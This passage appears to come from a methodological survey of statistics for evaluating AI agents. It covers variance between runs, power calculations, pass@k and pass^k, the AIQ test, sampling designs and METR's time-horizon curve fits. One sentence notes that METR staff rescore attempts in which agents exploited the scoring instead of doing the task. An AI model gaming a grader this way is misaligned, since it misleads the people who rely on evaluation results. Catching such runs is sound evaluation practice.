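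Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative for grouped results like these. Their model draws each group's success rate from a Beta distribution with overall mean θ and a concentration *d*. A large *d* means the groups have similar success rates, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(*d* + 1). To fit the model, a program draws thousands of pairs of θ and *d* from broad priors, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted θ values as the interval. In their simulations of grouped questions, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. A common correction to the standard error for grouped data gave too little coverage when there were few questions. Experimenters can also use the hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples tasks and then the runs within each task, as *PhysDesignBench* (2026) does.

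### How large a difference an experiment can detect

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of run-to-run variation covered here. It tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which agents edit code to make hidden tests pass. The study combined three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and two settings for how randomly the model picks words. It ran each of the 12 combinations on the full set ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

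Across ten evaluations with the same setup, the gap between the best and worst score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run a model also introduce small differences. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased its next thought differently. One run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

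To find how many evaluations a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use a power calculation. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, each agent needs

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 16σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between repeats and Δ is the difference to detect. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 evaluations per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. Each evaluation covers all 500 problems, so 36 of them amount to 18,000 attempts per agent. Many published improvements are about 2 or 3 points and come from a single evaluation.

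Nine evaluations can establish a gain on SWE-bench Verified. Because the calculation holds the 500 problems fixed, more repeats can't show that the gain would carry over to other software problems.

In a graded experiment the usual comparison is between two levels, which have different instances. The same formula then applies to the number of instances per level, with σ² replaced by σ_b² + σ_w²/*T*. This is at most 0.25 for one run per instance, so about 4/Δ² instances are enough. The table also shows the effect of ten runs per instance when the mean is near 0.5 and the intraclass correlation is 0.6:

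| Drop to detect | Instances per level, one run each | Instances per level, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 25 | 16 (160 runs) |
| 20 points | 100 | 64 (640 runs) |
| 10 points | 400 | 256 (2,560 runs) |

Potapov's design of ten mazes with ten runs each would reliably detect a 20-point drop between levels if all the mazes at a level were equally hard. If the correlation between runs on the same maze were 0.6, the smallest drop it could reliably detect would be about 51 points.

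Comparing two agents is easier when both run on the same instances, because each instance's difficulty affects both and largely cancels out of the difference between their scores. *DeltaScience* (2026) ran 11 agents five times on each of 65 scientific tasks. The model HY4 averaged 38.3 with one set of supporting software and 27.3 with another. The separate 95% intervals, 30.0 to 46.9 and 20.5 to 34.8, overlap, but the average task-by-task difference was 11.0 points, with an interval of 6.7 to 15.4, which excludes zero.

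An agent's results can also vary substantially between runs of a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each and scored the results by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. After they excluded ten runs that broke the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages.

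When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model by their averages over three runs, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take about 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another. These estimates depend on the gaps they observed between the agents, so they illustrate the scale of the problem but don't set a general quota. They also cover only one task, and even 113 runs of it would not measure how much results vary between tasks.

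An experimenter can avoid tailoring the design to the result by choosing Δ in advance. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends setting Δ to the smallest difference that would change a decision and estimating σ from a pilot. Jarmak cites advice from reinforcement learning to use at least 20 pilot runs, and suggests three repeats per configuration as a bare minimum. In one of Jarmak's tests, one coding setup led by 0.054 after a single run, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs of each setup, the lead on that task was zero and the overall difference was 0.0035.

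### Success at least once and success every time

Two levels can have the same mean success rate even when the agent's successes are spread very differently across instances. Two other measures distinguish such cases. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of an instance succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. Pass@*k* is useful when the user can check several attempts and keep a good one, and pass^*k* when the user relies on the agent to get the same kind of job right every day.

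For an instance with success rate *p*, they equal 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. To estimate them from *c* successes in *T* runs, the experimenter counts the possible groups of *k* runs:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*T* − *c*, *k*) / C(*T*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*T*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Five successes in ten runs, for example, allow 45 pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 10 of the pairs and both fail in another 10, so pass@2 is 0.78 and pass^2 is 0.22. Simply squaring the observed success rate would give 0.25 for pass^2, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

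The experimenter has to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each instance before averaging over the level. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten runs on every instance at one level. At another level, it succeeds in all ten runs on half the instances and in none on the rest. Its mean success rate is 0.5 at both levels. At the first level, pass@5 is 0.996 and pass^5 is 0.004. At the second, both are 0.5 because retrying never changes the outcome.

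Real results fall in between. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved an average of 34.4% of problems in a single attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every problem had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%.

Agents can also score alike on one of the two measures and differ on the other. In DeltaScience, GPT-6.2 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro, each with its own supporting software, had similar pass@5 scores of 53.8% and 50.8%, but their pass^5 scores were 36.9% and 15.4%. Milletarì and Kundu found a similar contrast when they compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training. Its mean success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in each of five business settings, but its pass@20 barely changed. The training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

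The choice of measure also changes where a performance curve crosses a threshold. The example agent's success rate falls to 50% at about 23 steps for a single run, 67 steps for pass@5, and between four and five steps for pass^5. The pass^5 َfigure is lower because succeeding five times in a row at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task five times as long.

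## How to get the same precision from fewer runs

Reliably detecting a 10-point drop between two levels can take 400 instances at each. Experimenters can lower that number by reducing noise in their estimates or by running the agent mainly at the most informative levels. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that reduces noise in several ways.

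### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

The AIQ estimates universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's weighted average over all computable environments. For an agent π it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there. Nobody can compute the sum, since it has infinitely many terms and *K* is uncomputable. Researchers still use it as a conceptual yardstick, for example in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from general AI to superintelligence.

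Legg and Veness's estimate, the AIQ, is the agent's average reward over randomly drawn environment programs, with one trial in each. They draw each program bit by bit until it is complete. Each added bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ and the rewards need no further weighting. This avoids calculating *K*, which saves a lot of computation. The older C-test had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The drawback of sampling is that the experimenter knows only the length of one program for each environment, and a shorter one may exist.

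The programs need a language, called the reference machine. Legg and Veness chose BF, which has eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping, and they added a ninth that writes a random number. On each turn the program can read the agent's actions, and it writes a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation. In the default version, a cell can hold five values. One three-symbol program reads the latest action and writes it twice, so one of the five actions always gives a reward of +100. An agent should soon discover this. Many programs of about 30 symbols produced environments that Legg and Veness could not understand.

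Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn, which removes about 10%, so their score leaves out environments that take a lot of computation. They also discard programs that don't both read and write. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a similar test made of games, but instead of discarding slow programs, it suggests adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so that doubling the time counts the same as one extra bit.

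The first bit of each program determines whether all the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. Legg and Veness compared this random agent with five others. Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, which learns how much each action is worth in each situation. MC-AIXI builds a model of its environment and simulates futures before it acts. All except MC-AIXI, which is slow to run, attempted 10,000 programs per test. With 100,000 turns in each program, the scores rose in the order listed here, with MC-AIXI highest. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because its model takes a long time to learn.

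*Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) repeated the test with fresh programs. The four simpler learning agents scored within 1.4 points of their original results. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before with 1,000 turns and 4.3 points lower with 100,000, perhaps because its original settings are unknown. Among 840 combinations of MC-AIXI settings, those that planned a single step ahead averaged 39.8, and the rest averaged 49.5. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) later tested PPO and a simpler related algorithm. Both reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning but needed more training.

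### Dependence on the reference machine

An environment that a short program can describe in one language may need a long program in another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that changing the language can change how agents compare.

Hibbard (2009) proves in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the effect can be extreme. He constructs a language in which the program "1" produces any environment he chooses. Programs that start with between one and *n* zeros followed by a 1 never finish, and programs that start with *n* + 1 zeros run the rest of their code in an ordinary language. The chosen environment gets a weight of 1/2, while all the others together weigh less than 1/1,000 if *n* is 10.

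*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, gets almost the maximum score in some language. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest in its own language, can score almost zero in another. The proof puts nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever otherwise.

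These languages are contrived, and Legg and Veness expected a simple language to give sensible results. In their tests, the results were qualitatively the same with 2, 10 or 20 symbols per cell as with 5. In Vadinský's replication, however, every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of symbols grew, and the ranking changed, possibly because the agents' settings were too closely tuned to five symbols. Vadinský (2018) gives a fuller account of the replication in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* and judges the test reliable but sensitive to its settings and reference machine.

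The weights are also disputed. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Hibbard suggests that longer programs pose harder questions and arguably deserve more weight. A performance curve avoids this dispute by reporting each level separately, but its horizontal axis can still depend on the reference machine.

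*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses language models as reference machines to measure the difficulty of sequences that agents have to continue, such as the weekdays backwards interleaved with the months. A sequence's difficulty is the fewest bits of hint the reference model needs to continue it, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate fell to two thirds at 129 bits when Qwen3-14B was the reference, at 125 with Phi-4 and at 194 with Qwen3-8B. The ranking of the twelve tested models was nearly the same whichever reference was used, so it seems much more robust than the number of bits.

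### Stratified sampling

To reduce the noise in the AIQ, Legg and Veness sorted programs into groups, or strata, by properties such as length and the presence of certain symbol patterns. The overall estimate is the average of the strata's mean scores, weighted by each stratum's share of all programs. Its variance is

variance = Σ *p*ᵢ² σᵢ² / *N*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of stratum *i*, σᵢ is the standard deviation of scores within it, and *N*ᵢ is the number of runs it gets. If each stratum gets exactly its share of the *N* runs, the variance is Σ *p*ᵢσᵢ² / *N*. Plain random sampling has this variance plus a further amount for the differences between the strata's means. The best allocation makes *N*ᵢ proportional to *p*ᵢσᵢ, which lowers the variance to

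(Σ *p*ᵢσᵢ)² / *N*

Suppose 90% of programs have a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, and the other 10% have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 50. For 1,000 runs, the results are:

| Allocation | Runs in the smaller stratum | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 100 | 0.59 |
| By share | 100 | 0.52 |
| Optimal | 526 | 0.30 |

Random sampling would need about 3,900 runs to match the last row. Legg and Veness also got roughly a fourfold gain. With HLQ(λ), their sampler cut the proportion of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and drew more with 20 to 40.

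The standard deviations are usually unknown at the start, so Legg and Veness used a method from *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods* (Jourdain and Etoré, 2007). The program allocates the first batch of runs as if all the standard deviations were equal. After each batch, it recalculates them from every run so far and uses the new values to allocate the next batch, with at least one run in every stratum. The final estimate uses all the runs, and its variance approaches the minimum as they accumulate.

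According to *Adaptive stratified sampling for non-smooth problems* (2021), stratifying never does worse than random sampling if the standard deviations are correct. But it can do worse if they are poorly estimated. *Simulation Model Calibration with Dynamic Stratification and Adaptive Sampling* (2024) describes a hybrid that starts by allocating runs by share and switches to the optimal rule later. The risk of poor estimates is especially high with pass-or-fail results. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time in a stratum, its first five runs there will all fail about one time in three. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the stratum gets almost no further runs.

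The optimal allocation gives the most precise estimate only for the overall average. To estimate a performance curve, experimenters can stratify within each level, perhaps by the length of the shortest route through a maze.

### Shared instances and opposite pairs

When comparing two agents, Legg and Veness gave both the same programs, a technique called common random numbers. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If each agent's estimate has variance *v* and the two have correlation ρ,

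variance of the difference = 2*v*(1 − ρ)

If each agent's score has variance *v* across instances, the difference between two agents' scores has variance 2*v* when they run on separate instances. When they run on the same instances and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.4*v*, a fifth as much. Running both agents on 100 shared instances therefore estimates the difference as precisely as running each on 500 separate ones.

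Single runs rarely correlate that strongly. Even if exactly the same instances are hard for both agents, the correlation between their single runs only equals the intraclass correlation. If that is 0.6, testing both agents on the same instances cuts the variance of the difference between them to two fifths of what it would be with separate instances. The same method can compare two complexity levels if the generator can keep a maze's walls and add rivers.

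Running both agents on the same seeds usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, but not of either score, because those seeds may be unusually easy for both agents. If one agent tends to fail where the other succeeds, sharing seeds makes the comparison less precise. A developer who repeatedly picks the version that wins on the same seeds will also gradually fit the agent to those seeds.

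An antithetic pair is two runs designed to err in opposite directions. The average of a pair has variance *v*(1 + ρ)/2, where *v* is now the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between the two. A pair is therefore more precise than two independent runs if ρ is negative, and less precise if it is positive. Legg and Veness ran each program once with its rewards as written and once with them reversed. If a program gives a reward of +50 whatever the agent does, the two results cancel exactly. In the program that gives +100 for one action, a good learner does well both ways, so pairing removes no noise. The gain was very large for the random agent but typically less than 1.5-fold for the others.

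### Placing runs near the threshold

Runs at some levels are more useful than others for estimating where a curve crosses 50%. Suppose an experimenter spreads 120 runs of the example agent evenly over 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps and fits an exponential curve. The estimated horizon of 23 steps has a standard error of about 3.4 steps. Putting all 120 runs at 52 steps, where the agent succeeds about 20% of the time, would reduce the standard error to 2.6 steps, the lowest possible for this curve with 120 runs.

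That plan requires knowing the answer in advance, and results from a single level can't show whether the curve is exponential. A sensible compromise is to start with a coarse grid and then use a finer one, for example ten runs at each of the six levels and then 60 more between 20 and 80 steps.

Psychophysicists, who measure the faintest light or sound a person can detect, adjust the intensity after every trial. The simplest method is a staircase, which makes the task harder after a success and easier after a failure. It settles around the level with 50% success. If the staircase requires two successes in a row before making the task harder, it settles where the chance of two successes, *p*², is 0.5, so the success rate *p* is about 71%. For the example agent, that level is 11 steps.

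QUEST, a Bayesian method from vision research, uses all the results so far to choose the level for the next run. The experimenter lists possible thresholds, assigns each a plausibility and assumes a shape for the curve. After each run, the program multiplies each threshold's plausibility by the probability of the observed result if that threshold were correct, then rescales the plausibilities to sum to 1. It sets the next run at the current best estimate of the threshold.

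Take five possible horizons for an agent with an exponential curve, all equally plausible at first. The best estimate here is the candidate nearest to their weighted average on a logarithmic scale, which is 20. The agent succeeds at 20 steps, so the estimate rises to 40, where the agent fails:

| Possible horizon | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
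| After a success at 20 steps | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| After a failure at 40 steps | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The third run goes back to 20 steps. The process ends after a set number of runs or when the plausible range is narrow enough.

QUEST normally treats the slope of the curve as known. The psi method estimates both the threshold and the slope by keeping a plausibility for every pair of values. Before each run, it calculates, for every available level, what the plausibilities would be after a success and after a failure. It measures the uncertainty left after each outcome by the entropy, −Σ *w* log₂ *w*, where the *w* are the plausibilities. It then averages the two entropies, weighted by the predicted chances of success and failure, and runs the agent at the level with the lowest average. Some of these runs fall well away from the threshold, where they give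 more information about the slope.

For tasks without a generator, difficulties estimated from earlier results can replace the complexity levels. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) fits item response models to 287 evaluations of an agent and uses the models to choose questions for later evaluations. This could give misleading results if a new version of the agent finds different questions hard.

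All these methods concentrate runs in a small region and rely on an assumed curve. If success falls, recovers and falls again, a staircase can settle where the curve first crosses the target success rate and miss the other crossings. If the assumed slope is wrong, QUEST can give a narrow range that misses the threshold. Setting aside perhaps a fifth of the runs for a fixed grid gives some protection, and each run should use a fresh instance so that one odd maze doesn't skew the search.

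With two settings, such as maze size and number of rivers, the threshold is a boundary between combinations of settings. Level-set estimation locates it by fitting a smooth surface to the measured success rates, with an error range at each combination. A combination counts as above 50% success if its whole range is above 50%, and as below if its whole range is below. New runs go to the undecided combinations until none are left or the budget runs out. The surface is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that neighbouring combinations have similar success rates, so it can hide a sudden drop.

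Inputs with success rates close to the required rate can use up most of the runs. One simulation in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) requires a 95% success rate on each of 100 inputs, and five of them succeed 93% of the time. An input at 93% needs about 625 runs before a 95% confidence interval around that rate, using the normal approximation, excludes the required 95%. An input at 75% needs only about 18. An experimenter who doesn't care about a two-point difference should say so in advance and stop earlier.

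### Deciding when to stop

The number of runs can also depend on the results so far. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for evaluating software-engineering systems, keeps sampling until the confidence interval is narrow enough, subject to a minimum number of runs and a token budget. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation planned as 200 items with ten runs each, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the trials across nine validation settings, with overall conclusions equivalent to the full run's.

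Such rules can stop too early near zero. An agent with a 10% success rate fails its first ten runs about 35% of the time. The normal interval then has zero width, so a rule based on it would stop. A Wilson interval helps, and Pilditch's tool samples more cautiously as measured performance approaches zero.

Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping as soon as a difference is significant, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. An experimenter who wants to check along the way needs a stricter significance level for each check, set before the first run.

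### Rare failures and rare successes

Suppose a dangerous layout occurs in 1 of every 1,000 instances, and an agent fails in 10% of those and in no others. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value would take about a million ordinary runs.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous layout more common and corrects for the change. If *f*(*x*) is the normal probability of instance *x* and *g*(*x*) its probability in the altered generator, then

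failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), summed over the failed runs

If half the instances have the dangerous layout, each failure there counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 1,900 runs now give the same precision.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the experimenter has misjudged where failures happen. Suppose the agent also fails in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary layouts, which doubles its true failure rate. The 1,900 runs include only about 950 ordinary layouts, so they will probably contain no such failure. The estimate will then be half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. If one such failure does occur, it is weighted as about 2 failures and raises the estimate to roughly six times the true rate.

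Splitting suits outcomes that an agent reaches in stages, such as a rare success in Potapov's mazes. Suppose 20% of runs find the key, 25% of those open the chest, and 20% of those find the exit. The overall success rate is 1%, and an ordinary experiment would need 9,900 runs to estimate it to within a tenth of its value. With splitting, the experimenter saves the state of each run that finds the key, starts many new runs from those states, and does the same at the chest. The estimate is the product of the three stage rates. If the runs were independent, about 1,100 per stage, or 3,300 partial runs in total, would be enough for the same precision.

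Copies of one saved run are not fully independent, because they share a maze and a history. If only a few runs reach the chest, copying them hundreds of times adds little information. For each copy, the simulator must restore everything that affects the rest of the run, including the agent's memory and its remaining moves.

### Confirming a threshold with fresh runs

The most serious risk in an adaptive search is testing for a threshold on the same data that suggested it. If an agent succeeds half the time at each of ten levels, with 20 runs per level, the largest drop between neighbouring levels will average about 24 percentage points by chance alone. Testing each of the nine gaps for a drop at the 5% significance level gives roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

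The simplest remedy is to use the first scan only to locate the largest drop, then test for that drop with new instances and new seeds. Combining the results of both scans doesn't fix the problem, because the lucky or unlucky runs that made the drop stand out are still in the data. If fresh runs are impractical, the experimenter can simulate the whole search many times on a smooth curve with no cliff and see how often it finds a drop as large as the observed one.

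## How a performance curve is fitted

The runs give a success rate at each complexity level tested, but an experimenter usually wants a value between those levels, such as the complexity at which success falls to 50%. Estimating it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. A stronger assumption removes more of the noise but can bias the estimate if it is wrong.

### From separate means to a smooth curve

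Suppose the example agent attempts 20 runs at each of six levels. Its successes give the first row below, and the other rows are two curves fitted to the same 120 runs:

| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level means | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Isotonic fit | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Logistic fit | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

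If we join the mean success rates at each level with straight lines, with steps on a logarithmic scale, the curve crosses 50% at 27 steps. This method assumes almost nothing about the curve's shape, so a real sudden drop would stay visible. But it doesn't smooth out the noise in each point, which comes from only 20 runs. Success seems to rise between 10 and 20 steps, which for this agent can only be luck.

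Isotonic regression finds the curve that fits the data most closely without ever rising. Its usual algorithm goes through the levels from easy to hard. When a level has a higher success rate than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both rates with their average, and it keeps merging with earlier levels until no rate is higher than the one before it. Here it merges the 10-step and 20-step levels and moves the 50% point to 26 steps. The method assumes only that each level is at least as hard as the one before, which is false if the designer has put the levels in the wrong order. The fitted curve is made of flat stretches and sudden drops, so it can suggest an abrupt fall in performance where the data has none.

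A spline is a chain of short polynomial curves that join smoothly at points called knots. More knots let it follow the data more closely, including the noise. To stop a spline from wiggling, statisticians can build it from pieces that only rise, add them with non-negative weights, and turn the sum upside down, which gives a curve that never rises. Six levels are too few to justify the extra work. Splines are more useful when there are hundreds of tasks, each with its own complexity.

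The logistic curve has only two parameters, and here it puts the 50% point at 19 steps, when the true value is 23. An exponential curve fitted to the same runs gives 22.5 because it has the right shape for this agent. With a real agent, however, nobody knows the right shape beforehand.

### The logistic curve

For a task of length or complexity *t*, the logistic curve gives

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

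where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. It is easier to read in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal (*h*/*t*)^β. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. If β is 0.6, it cuts them by about a third.

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is a quarter. Two agents with the same 50% horizon of 12 hours can therefore differ a great deal in how reliable they are on shorter tasks:

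| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, β = 1 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 38 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Horizon, β = 0.6 | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |

The usual way to choose *h* and β is maximum likelihood. A program takes the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to each run's actual outcome, adds these up over all the runs, and searches for the *h* and β that give the highest total. A failure lowers the total by 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, but by 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%, so a handful of unexpected failures can outweigh many ordinary results.

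### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies this curve to software tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, *t* is how long a task takes a human expert. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can work by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

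The version of the suite that METR used until November 2026 has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and range in length from one second to more than 20 hours. METR hires skilled people to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the average. These people have about five years of relevant experience but no prior knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

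Each agent usually attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks most attempts as passed or failed. Staff then look for attempts where the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

Tasks in one family tend to succeed or fail together, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks thus counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times. With *S* for the share of an agent's runs that succeeded on a task and *p* for the curve's prediction, the program maximises

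Σ *w* × ( *S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*) )

over all tasks, where *w* is the task's weight. It does this separately for each agent.

The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks, then runs, and refits the curve each time with new weights. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. The intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate.

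A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the agent has an even chance at every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

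### A few failures on easy tasks

In early 2026, METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting program, which had been maximising ten times the sum above minus β². Statisticians use such penalties to keep estimates from taking extreme values, a technique called regularization, but this one made every curve a little too flat. A strong agent's 50% horizon is longer than most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through its results reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. For a weak agent, whose horizon is shorter than most of the tasks, the flattening tended to make the estimate too short. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

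The same month, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note on what else could change the estimates. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours. Like other models, it occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy for it. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over 2 hours.

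The slope explains the paradox. The reported horizons imply that β was about 0.6 in the original fit and above 0.9 in the modified one. These are the success rates the two curves predict:

| Task length | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | 98% | 91% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 37% |
| *h* = 9 hours, β = 0.92 | 99.7% | 96% | 88% | 68% | 43% | 25% |

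A logistic curve has to be shallow to fit a 2% failure rate on one-minute tasks, so it also declines slowly on long tasks. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore raise the agent's estimated success rate on tasks that take a day and a half.

One remedy is to cap the predicted chance of success. METR tried multiplying every prediction by 0.995, a figure loosely guided by research on how often people fail at trivial tasks. A failure can then lower the log-likelihood by at most 5.3, however easy the task was. The note also tried curves with thicker tails, a Weibull curve from survival analysis, and a fit that minimises squared errors. Other fits took their shape from the data, including isotonic regression, a monotone spline with 15 knots, a rolling average and LOESS, which fits a straight line around each point and gives nearby tasks more weight. Across these methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon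 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two, while results for other models varied less. Most alternatives gave recent models shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons than the standard curve.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all the models predicted best on both error measures. A couple of hundred tasks aren't enough to estimate a separate slope for each model well, and the resulting noise seems to hurt the predictions more than the added flexibility helps them. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits did almost as well as the best one.

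With a common slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 8.4 hours, and every model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. The common slope improves predictions, but the 80% horizon then adds no separate information, so the fit can't show whether one agent is steadier than another with the same 50% horizon.

### Errors in the complexity scale

Human completion times are estimates, unlike the size of a generated maze, which is known exactly. METR fits its curve as if these times were exact. According to the note's estimate, which is based on comparing people who finished the same task, 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For expert estimates, the factor is about four.

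Errors of this size make the fitted curve less steep than the true one. If an agent succeeds at every task under four hours and fails at every longer one, its true success rate drops from 100% to zero at four hours. But if the task lengths are as noisy as the expert estimates, about a quarter of the tasks that truly take two hours will be labelled as longer than four. The experimenter would see successes and failures mixed on both sides of four hours and would fit a gradual slope.

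The longest labels are also more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, because an extreme value in noisy data is usually partly due to chance. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. The 80% horizons are too low, because they depend on nearly certain success below some length, and long tasks with labels that are too short add failures there.

METR's simplest check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. That lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

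The other check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the noise out of the data, but it's easy to add more and see what happens:

1. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, where 1 means as much again (in variance) as the data already contain.
2. Multiply the task lengths by random errors of that size, fit the curve and record the horizon. METR did this 200 times for each λ.
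3. Fit a trend in which the horizon grows by a factor of e^(*k*λ).
4. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, where there would be no noise at all, by multiplying the observed horizon by e^(−*k*).

For Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizons were close together even though the curves had disagreed before:

| Curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 hours | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
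| Logistic, capped at 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 1.4 hours |
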